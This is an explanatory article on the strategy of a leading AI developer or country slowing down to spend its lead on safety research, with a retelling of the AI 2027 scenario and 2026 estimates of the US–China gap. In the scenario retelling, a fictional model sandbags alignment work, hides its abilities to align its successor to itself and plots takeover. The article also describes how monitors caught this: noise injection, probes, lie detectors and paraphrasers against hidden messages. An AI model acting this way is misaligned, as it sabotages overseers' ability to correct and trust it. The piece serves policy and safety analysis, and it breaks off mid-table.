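# Spending a National AI Lead on Safety: The Case for Slowing Down While Ahead

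## What it means to spend a lead on safety

Spending a lead on safety, also called "burning the lead", is a proposed strategy for a country or company that is ahead of its rivals in developing advanced artificial intelligence. The leader slows its work on more capable systems and uses the time for safety research while its rivals catch up. In the version that matters most for policy, the United States leads China by a matter of months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers, made the strategy widely known. The race continues in one of its endings, and the leader slows down in the other.

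Time matters because AI companies are trying to build systems that do AI research themselves. If they succeed, progress could become too fast for anyone to check that one system is safe before it helps build the next. A lead over the nearest competitor gives the leader time for such checks without needing the competitor's agreement.

### A seven-month lead, and the terms it needs

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another in AI capability, usually measured as the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China. On 1 January all American companies stop improving their models, while Chinese companies continue at their usual pace. By 1 August the two countries are level, a point called parity, and the Americans have had seven months to study the systems they already had.

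A full halt is the simplest case, but the Americans could also continue frontier research, meaning research on the most capable models of the day, at less than its maximum speed. This is known as pacing. If they continue at half the Chinese speed, the gap closes by half a month every month, so the same lead lasts fourteen months. (The duration is the lead divided by the difference in speed.) By then, both countries have systems seven months more advanced than the ones the Americans started with. Better AI can help with safety research, but these systems may also be the danger the Americans wanted to put off.

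The example also ignores that the follower's speed probably depends on the leader's. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation. The paper put the raw American lead at about four to eight months but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the raw lead because much of China's progress comes from American models and ideas, and a halt would cut off the supply of new ones.

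A lead can also shrink much faster than rivals could close it through their own research, because a model can be stolen. The numbers that make up a trained model, called its weights, are stored in a file, and whoever copies them has the model and the results of years of research.

Compute, the hardware available for training, running and experimenting with AI models, is much harder to steal. It is also finite, and a chip running safety experiments is not training a stronger model, so reallocating compute is a practical way for a government or company to slow down. One of the AI Futures Project's options would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Requiring companies to use all their compute for customers would amount to a pause.

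Much of the safety research would go into alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *AI 2027* describes a company that writes a document of rules and principles and trains its model to follow it, but has no reliable way to look inside the model and confirm that the training worked. A model that behaves well in tests may be aligned, or it may have merely learned what testers reward. Developers would spend much of the extra months trying to tell which is true.

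The last two terms concern speed. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The definition in *AI 2027* has some fine print that matters here:

- It counts only better algorithms, which the scenario's authors take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, and AI help does not speed that up in the same way. A multiplier of 10 therefore raises overall progress only about fivefold.
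- It includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so it is much lower than the speed at which the AIs think.
- It is relative. If human researchers would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would hit the same wall after 18 to 37 days.

An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability that could follow once AI systems do most AI research, because each generation speeds up work on the next. In the scenario's fictional timeline, the research-speed multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 that June and 50 that September. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business column that follows the group's publications, reports that by August 2026 the group estimated real progress at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed.

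An intelligence explosion increases the amount of progress in each month of lead. At the pace of human research, a follower seven months behind lacks seven months of algorithmic progress. If AI makes the follower's algorithmic progress ten times faster throughout those seven months, the same gap contains seventy months of progress at the human pace, or almost six years. This makes the lead more useful for safety, since the leader could stop with far better AI assistants than its rival has, but it also makes the lead harder to give up. Defence officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether six months might be enough to leave an opponent defenceless in cyberwarfare, and a government that believed this would have an obvious reason to keep its whole lead.

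### The argument in five premises

The case for spending a lead has the following parts:

1. A lead exists, and it is large enough to be worth spending.
2. The leader can keep the lead from leaking away through theft and copying.
3. Time converts into safety: researchers with more months produce systems that are less dangerous.
4. Someone with the authority to slow down will choose to do so.
5. Reaching parity, or nearly reaching it, is less bad than continuing at full speed with unsafe systems.

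Anyone who accepts all five claims has a strong reason to favour slowing down. But any one of them can be false even if the other four are true, and people who reject the strategy often reject different claims.

The AI Futures Project concedes that American companies are far from secure against state intelligence services. If China can steal each new model soon after training, the United States may be months ahead in research and still have almost no lead to spend. The group nonetheless counts this as a reason to slow down, because racing ahead under poor security would give China superhuman systems right after American companies built them. Slowing down while urgently improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead later. Poor security therefore weakens the simple form of the argument, but it doesn't clearly favour speed.

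The extra time might also fail to make AI safer. In *AI 2027*, developers spend months testing a model called Agent-3, but the results don't show whether it has properly absorbed the rules or is only following them until it can act otherwise. If seven more months of testing were equally inconclusive, the leader would lose its lead and know little more than before. The case for slowing down depends on research methods that can settle such questions in the time available.

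A company lead and a national lead differ in who has the authority to use them. A company lead is the margin over all rivals, including domestic ones, while a national lead is the margin over the next country. An American company might be seven months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company. If it halts for more than a month, its domestic rival takes the lead, and the choice of whether to slow down passes to people who may care less about safety. A government willing to hold back all its companies together could make the full seven months available.

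Unlike the others, the fifth premise compares two bad outcomes. To illustrate how a regulator might set a limit on risk, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if AI development proceeds at full speed, which regulation could cut to around 40 percent with the United States still ahead. With numbers like these, giving up a lead looks like a small loss. Someone who put the risk at 2 percent, and who saw parity between China and the United States as a grave danger in itself, could accept the other premises and still refuse to give up the lead.

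The group's own version would not have the United States give up its whole lead. The group argues that the country could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That is a reasonable reply to the fear of falling behind, but it leaves less time for safety work. A country with a seven-month lead that insists on keeping two months in reserve can spend only five. It also has to stop spending its lead at that point, which is when it most needs to continue if the safety work is going badly.

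Spending a lead on safety can still help if some of the premises only partly hold. A lead that shrinks a little still leaves some weeks for safety work, and slow research may still catch the worst problems. But the decision to slow down is closer to all-or-nothing, because the size of the lead hardly matters if nobody with authority makes that decision.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a lead could allow for caution predates the 2025 scenario. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy American lead over China would provide a margin for safety, as part of his case for getting and staying ahead. The idea appeals to people who otherwise disagree, because those who want the United States to win can see a larger lead as good in itself, while those who fear the technology can see it as time for safety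 work.

*AI 2027* followed in April 2025, illustrating the trade through a scenario with two endings, a slowdown and a race. It presented the scenario as a forecast and expressly said it was not a recommendation. Later, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked possible strategies by the political will they require and estimated how much time each would allow for safety work. There might be ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years with a committed US government acting to secure a lead, and two to nine months with only a willing company in the lead.

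In 2026 the discussion moved from scenarios to policy. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the think tank IFP's count, called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. They asked for international coordination, which differs from one country slowing down alone. In August the AI Futures Project said it may be good to begin domestically and expand into an international arrangement. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Hamamoto recounts that at the end of that month Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that the race would slow significantly if leading companies cut the share of compute they devote to AI research from around half to about 10 percent.

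### One name, two plans

The labels for these plans change across the literature, which can be confusing. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the AI Futures Project's blog in late 2025, set out the letters the group was then using internally. In Plan B, also called "burn the lead", the US government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages projects that will not cooperate, including Chinese ones, and then spends the lead on alignment research done largely by AI. Plan C is a slowdown led by companies, with little government involvement.

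In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own recommendation, *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) until 2040. *AI 2040* labels "fight China" Plan B and "burn the lead" Plan C.

| Plan | Greenblatt, 2025 | Marsh, late 2025 | *AI 2040*, July 2026, per Hamamoto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
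| A | Strong international cooperation, about 10 years | International agreement with verification | Verified slowdown |
| B | US government secures 1–3 years | **Burn the lead**: government-backed, with sabotage | Fight China: sabotage widens the lead, which then goes to safety |
| C | Leading company uses its 2–9 months | Slowdown led by companies | **Burn the lead**: leading company spends part of its lead |
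| D | Small safety team, limited compute | Race | Race |
| S | – | – | Indefinite halt |

The plans themselves barely differ across the rows. In each row, the government secures the lead under Plan B, and a company uses the lead it happens to have under Plan C. But the nickname "burning the lead" is not always attached to the same plan, so a 2025 remark that burning the lead involves sabotage is accurate about Marsh's Plan B and wrong about Plan C in *AI 2040*.

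The nickname also covers only part of the idea. Plan B in *AI 2040* spends a lead too, after enlarging it by force. Hamamoto describes a variant called C+, in which the US uses domestic regulation to slow all American companies but does not sabotage China. C+ most closely matches the national strategy in the seven-month example and the pacing proposals of August 2026.

### How it differs from a treaty or an indefinite halt

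One side can spend a lead alone, whereas under a verified treaty both sides slow down and each can check that the other is doing so. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes a system of checks in which the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and put them all in data centres that both countries can audit. The design assumes that each government will cheat if it can.

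The United States would also give up its advantage under such a treaty, and the same essay suggests that China might agree partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. But the United States would get Chinese restraint in return, while a country that spends its lead alone gets only time. The AI Futures Project puts that time at a year or so at most, compared with years and potentially decades under an international agreement. The advantage of acting alone is that it doesn't require China's agreement.

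Plan S in *AI 2040* is an indefinite halt to progress at the frontier. As Hamamoto summarises the scenario, existing models keep running, but a global moratorium rules out large training runs and research into better algorithms. In an online discussion, one of the authors at the AI Futures Project called it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Like a treaty, it depends on other countries joining. If the United States stopped alone and stayed stopped after China had drawn level, it would have no lead left to spend, and China would move ahead.

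The strategy can last only as long as the lead. As the lead runs out, the leader faces the choice Marsh describes for whoever is in front: race on and hand control to superhuman AI, sabotage the competitors, or make a deal with them. The months of safety work could make racing on less dangerous, and they leave time to negotiate a deal.

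## How the slowdown ending of AI 2027 spends a two-month lead

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is fiction, but it gives enough numbers to track the American lead month by month. The United States starts two months ahead and has lost that lead by December 2027. It recovers because it still has far more compute than China, an advantage that slowing down has not used up.

Two fictional companies represent the United States and China. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, and DeepCent leads the Chinese effort, which the government has merged into a single project.

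| Month | OpenBrain's model | US multiplier | Chinese multiplier | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | 10 | US two months ahead, with OpenBrain at twice China's compute |
| October 2027 | Agent-4, then Safer-1 | 70, then 20 | – | US lead shrinking |
| December 2027 | Safer-1 | – | – | Level, but OpenBrain has five times China's compute |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | about 70 | – | OpenBrain back at its October level |
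| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | 150 | Small US lead, with sabotage slowing China by 40 percent |
| April 2028 | Safer-4 | – | – | China still close behind |

(The January multiplier is an inference from a footnote that puts Safer-2 roughly level with Agent-4 in October.)

### Two months ahead

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland think such gaps are wider than public releases suggest, and they explain why in the scenario's footnotes. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, one month after OpenAI's comparable o1. But OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, so it presumably had something as good as R1 well before o1 came out. In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind.

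DeepCent's multiplier is 10 in August, the same as OpenBrain's in June, which fits a two-month lead. But DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it lacks compute. At that pace, it would need roughly four months, until December, to reach OpenBrain's August level.

American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, while China has 10 percent. The White House draws up a plan to hand the other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain if the lead comes under threat.

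In September OpenBrain gets Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and soon finds signs that it is sabotaging work on alignment. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which is what one would expect if the model had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes that roughly detect what a model is thinking about also show copies of Agent-4 dwelling on deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design something more transparent. Opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the lead. In October a joint committee of company and government representatives narrowly votes to slow down.

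### Going backwards

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies have been communicating, so that they have to write to each other in English. Weaker models read all the messages and pick out lies, which the alignment team uses to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers. This multiplies its alignment expertise by five, since only about ten people on the project had at least a year's experience with the problem.

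The larger team takes frozen versions of Agent-4 from one and two weeks earlier, isolates them and asks them all the same questions about their past research. The copies can't coordinate their stories, so their answers contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly learned to read a neural network's inner workings, and has hidden this so it can align the next model to itself. OpenBrain now has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

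OpenBrain loses most of its lead when it replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1. Agent-4 had a multiplier of 70, while Safer-1 barely reaches 20, which is less than OpenBrain had in August. Because OpenBrain falls back to a weaker model rather than simply pausing, DeepCent can catch up without ever matching Agent-4. By December the two companies have AIs of similar capability, and AI 2027 says the decision to put alignment first has "cost them the lead".

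The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because much of the lead consisted of Agent-4, and OpenBrain could not safely use Agent-4 for its strongest skill, designing the next AI.

### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in what the scenario calls neuralese, long lists of numbers that each model passes back to itself and that people can't read. Safer-1 returns to a written chain of thought, the text in which the AI models of 2025 worked through problems. OpenBrain makes it think in English and avoids training its thoughts to look nice, because that training could teach it to hide bad thoughts.

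Kokotajlo and Lifland describe some of the engineering. OpenBrain starts from Agent-2's initial training and removes the neuralese. It adds paraphrasers, which reword the model's thoughts so that the model can't easily hide messages in the phrasing. On large tasks, separate copies of the model make the plan, explain it and carry it out. OpenBrain has Agent-4 help with the training because humans alone can no longer keep up with frontier research.

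The work then goes as follows:

1. Safer-1 is misaligned but readable. Its training still rewards deception and power-seeking in much the same way as Agent-4's did, but people would see any substantial plotting in its written thoughts.
2. Researchers try many different training methods, and read the resulting models' thoughts to see which of the company's intended goals and principles have taken hold. Many of these models turn out misaligned, which is how the researchers learn what to change.
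3. Safer-2, ready in January 2028, keeps the readable design and has a training method that rewards the right goals instead of the appearance of them. It is the first model in the series that is both aligned and transparent.
4. Safer-3, in use by February, goes back to a more advanced design like Agent-4's. Humans can't follow its thinking directly, but Safer-2 can.
5. Safer-4, which Safer-3 designs, is superintelligent and arrives in April. OpenBrain plans to continue in the same way, with each model overseeing its successor.

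Everything after step 3 depends on Safer-2, the last model whose reasoning people can check themselves. If they misjudged it, they would be relying on a faulty model to oversee Safer-3, and then on Safer-3 to oversee Safer-4.

In the slowdown ending, AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding for alignment research. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without them. This speed is the only reason a few months make such a difference in the story. Whether alignment research could really go this fast is a separate question.

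Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so by the scenario's dates OpenBrain takes about three months to regain that capability with a model it can trust, slightly longer than its two-month lead. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the delay at "a few months" and say OpenBrain "burned their lead", but they don't calculate how long a lead the safety work requires.

### How compute replaces the lost months

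The US acts to save its lead in November, before DeepCent has fully caught up. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals. The rivals sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times China's share. The US as a whole has 70 percent, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the rest is in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure.

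The merger goes smoothly because the rival chief executives cooperate. They accept token payments and a place in the merged organisation, and they don't sue. According to a footnote to the August plan, their resistance could have made the merger "a huge political and legal nightmare".

Compute also matters more by this point. A company with fewer chips could once make up for the shortage with clever human researchers. By December 2027, AIs do all the AI research in both countries, and they need chips both to think and to run experiments.

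The United States sabotages DeepCent as well. American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow the company's progress by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent by February. By then Chinese computers are hard to break into directly, so the most promising targets are incoming chips, the few people involved and the power supply. China attacks OpenBrain too, but does less damage.

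In February, the multipliers are 200 for Safer-3 and 150 for DeepCent-1, the Chinese model. With five times the compute, the United States has a multiplier only a third higher. AI 2027 does not say whether the 150 includes the effect of the sabotage. If it doesn't, China's effective multiplier is about 90, and the sabotage widens the gap more than the better model does. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the multipliers "highly uncertain estimates", and for any above about 25 they assume AIs with substantially better research judgement than the best humans.

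The government could have moved the compute without slowing down, since the plan dated from August. The United States therefore had two advantages over China, a two-month lead and more compute, and the slowdown used up only the lead. A country with the same lead but no more compute than its rival could follow the same safety plan and end up level with it or behind.

The ending doesn't quite match either plan nicknamed "burning the lead". It shares government backing and sabotage with Marsh's Plan B, but in Plan B the government builds a lead of at least a year before spending it. In *AI 2027* the government spends two months first, then looks for a way to recover.

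### Parity without a deal

The brief period of parity in the story is dangerous because China fears that the American compute advantage will soon produce a lead it can never close. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. The American slowdown has allowed time for safety research, but it has not led to a treaty. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but they agree on nothing because neither government trusts the other to keep its word.

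The slowdown hasn't made China more careful either. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese leadership orders it to adopt an alignment method that is expected to take little time, and DeepCent picks one that everyone in the room thinks will probably work. Its next model, DeepCent-2, is completely misaligned.

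### No more time in April

In February, Safer-3 gives the American leadership three options: hold back and let China overtake them, race for a decisive advantage, or make a deal. Safer-3 still sees some risk of losing control of its successors, and thinks it could reduce that risk with more room to proceed cautiously. The president chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose".

In April the researchers have to judge whether Safer-4 is safe. It passes its tests, and the written case for its safety seems to hold up, but AIs produced most of both. If the researchers have missed something, they will find out too late to correct it. AI 2027 says, "Some beg for more time. But there is no more time". DeepCent is too close, so OpenBrain tells its AIs to continue.

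This scene complicates any reading of the ending as an argument for spending a lead. OpenBrain has five times China's compute and somewhat better AI, and it has reached the step at which a mistake would be hardest to undo, but it uses none of its new advantage to check for mistakes. AI 2027 doesn't state how many months the United States is ahead by then, so it is hard to tell how much time there was. In any case, the willingness to slow down that existed in October is gone.

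Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China, and the two AIs negotiate a treaty. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project says the US gets good terms because the Chinese AI is less capable and has less compute. So the US benefits from its compute advantage again, long after its time lead is gone.

### The same October, without the slowdown

The race ending starts from the same evidence, but the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. By November the American lead over DeepCent has grown from two months to three. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?"

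In the AI Futures Project's scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2030, a successor AI that the American and Chinese AIs designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Given those two outcomes, losing two months is obviously the better choice. But AI 2027 stipulates that Agent-4 is misaligned, while the officials in October only suspect it. If their suspicion had been wrong, slowing down would have given up the lead and brought the countries closer to war, for less benefit.

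### Why the authors don't recommend it

AI 2027 states more than once that its slowdown ending is a forecast, not a recommendation. It favors slowing down over racing, but it rejects many of the other decisions in the ending and considers the ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. It includes the ending partly to show a more hopeful way things could go, and it remarks that Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, seem to be aiming for something like it.

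The slowdown ending shows how a two-month lead might be enough, but the way it was written means it gives little evidence of how often it would be. The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown, they asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this harder overall, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

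The individual details are even less certain. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team had to fill in specifics it knew were unlikely. He recalls giving the particular goals that the AIs develop perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critic writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, admires the scenario but sees "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. He considers the race ending the only realistic one.

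Even the good ending leaves a small committee in control of superintelligent AI. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the group's later scenario *AI 2040*, describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group now wants several companies in several countries to advance slowly instead, and to be open about everything except their model weights.

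The scenario also assumes that OpenBrain's American rivals are about six months behind it, much further behind than DeepCent. In July 2027 they release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, so OpenBrain can stop for two months without any of them overtaking it. In an online discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a member of the scenario's team wrote that the real race had turned out closer than he had realised, though he still thought it reasonable to expect that within a few years one company would lead by a couple of months.

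AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), instead gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind. Both could pass OpenBrain if it stopped for two months, unless the government held them back too.

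## How large the US lead over China is and how it is measured

The slowdown in *AI 2027* begins when the US has a two-month lead. Most estimates of the real lead in 2026 are around six to eight months, though published figures range from two to nine. The figures vary mainly because people measure different things. Some compare released models, while others try to account for models that companies haven't released. The American advantage is much larger when measured by hardware.

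### Counting the months between releases

The usual way to measure the lead is to take a new Chinese model, find the first American model that was equally capable, and count the months between their release dates. This requires a common scale of capability, such as the index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

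The average was still a fair guide in late 2026. An Epoch report put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a similar figure of six and a half months.

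Epoch AI also publishes a shorter figure that is easy to confuse with this one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The figure compares open and closed models regardless of country, but most Chinese developers release their best models openly. If the best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, China was no further behind than they were, so its lag for that period would be closer to four months than seven.

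The same open-weight gap looks bigger when measured in index points. It averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is roughly seven months of progress. Both figures can be right because the frontier moves in jumps. When an American company releases a much stronger model, its rivals fall many points behind, even if the best American models were at their level only four months earlier.

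In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A country that wants to spend its lead needs the forward-looking figure, but almost all published figures are backward-looking because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

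Forecasts of when China will match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, give a rough measure of the US lead. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. *China's Mythos Moment*, from the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, includes two such forecasts. A co-founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) said China would match Mythos before the end of the year, and the American think tank IAPS estimated February 2027. Those dates imply gaps of up to eight months and about ten months, somewhat longer than the backward-looking estimates of six or seven months.

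### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, estimates the capability of AI models from their answers to a shared set of questions. It gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then measures the US lead by looking up when American models reached the same capability as a given Chinese model.

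CAISI (2026) used this method in an evaluation published on 1 May and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's capability scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving the same task.

DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of only about two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on one of these, PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The mathematics results alone would suggest that China had almost caught up, since V4 scored 96 percent and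 GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, a contest for school students.

DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap was larger than its test results suggested. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes the company's technical paper as putting V4 approximately 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. The three estimates for V4 therefore range from two to eight months. CAISI's seems the most trustworthy because CAISI had less opportunity to pick favourable tests, though as a US agency it has its own interests in the result.

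CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

### Why some people call the gap marginal

Many observers concluded in 2026 that the American lead was almost gone. The loudest claims came after the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a headline based largely on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking.

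A widely reported finding from Stanford University's annual AI Index in April also used Arena scores. Rogelberg (2026) covered the Stanford findings for Fortune in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. In March, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference that The Next Web (2026) gives as less than three percentage points. But a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. On the usual reading of such ratings, a 39-point lead means that the American model would win about 56 percent of votes between the two. Voters found the models nearly equal, but they were judging everyday answers, which don't show whether a model can do months of AI research.

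Kimi K3 did much worse on harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks based on real software flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models did in about 20. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary and don't convert them into a lead in months.

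Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile".

In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap between US and Chinese models at a record low of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports the underlying scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, as 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading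 Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 percent. China had not fallen that far behind in seven weeks, because the two indices contain different tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently added some on which Chinese models do worse. A gap between scores also shrinks as both models approach the maximum, even if one is far better at things the test doesn't cover.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the lowest estimate expressed in months. It estimates that the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its chip controls. That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 in the same spring, though it is close to what DeepSeek's own test results imply.

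Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, uses "marginal" more carefully in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He applies it to practical work such as drafting text, translating documents and writing routine code, where a company might not notice which country's model it was using. He also says the United States has a clear advantage at the cutting edge and an even more significant one in compute. His essay is therefore compatible with a lead of seven months, since a model that far behind can still write emails well.

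In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese models lag by "several months or more", but that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and robotics than about reaching human-level AI first. Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people often treat strengths in areas like these as evidence that China is catching up at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but can't turn the extra power into AI progress without enough advanced chips. Robots and cheap electricity may matter a great deal to the balance of power, but they don't reduce the time available for safety work.

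### Models that companies keep to themselves

Release dates don't account for models that companies have built but not yet released. The internal gap, which includes those models, is the public gap plus the time American companies hold back their models, minus the time Chinese companies hold back theirs. If American companies wait four months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait two, the internal gap is two months longer than the public gap.

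Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's analysis of how China would respond to an American slowdown therefore adds two months to the US lead, which would raise Epoch's estimate from seven months to nine. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same argument about o1 and R1. But the two months are the writer's personal estimate, and outsiders can't check it without access to both countries' unreleased models.

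The internal lag is the better measure for a leader deciding whether to pause, since its researchers already have the unreleased models. It can also change when the public lag doesn't, or the reverse. OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, an episode that *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists among the downsides of moving too fast. A cancelled model may still be part of the American lead, but it never appears on a chart of public releases. If American companies test their models for longer before release, China will seem to catch up even if its research hasn't sped up.

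### What the compute ratios count

The United States has far more compute than China, but the published ratios measure different things. Kahl puts American firms' share of global AI compute at roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms' share at 10 percent, or 7 to 1. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, puts the national advantage at about 9 to 1. He also estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

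The higher figure, 16 to 1, comes from IFP. ChinaTalk describes it as comparing the compute of the top American labs with that of the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours presents it as a comparison between the two countries. ChinaTalk's description is more specific, and it helps explain how both 16 to 1 and a national ratio of 9 to 1 can be right, since much of a country's compute is outside its top labs. 80,000 Hours also says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That ratio is much larger because many of the chips China uses are American.

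Compute ratios can be roughly converted into months. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months. The last column of the table applies that rule to the other ratios.

| Ratio | What it compares | Lead it would imply |
| --- | --- | --- |
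| 3.5 to 1 | One leading US lab and one Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | About 6 months |
| 7 to 1 | Compute controlled by US and Chinese firms (Foreign Affairs) | About 9 months |
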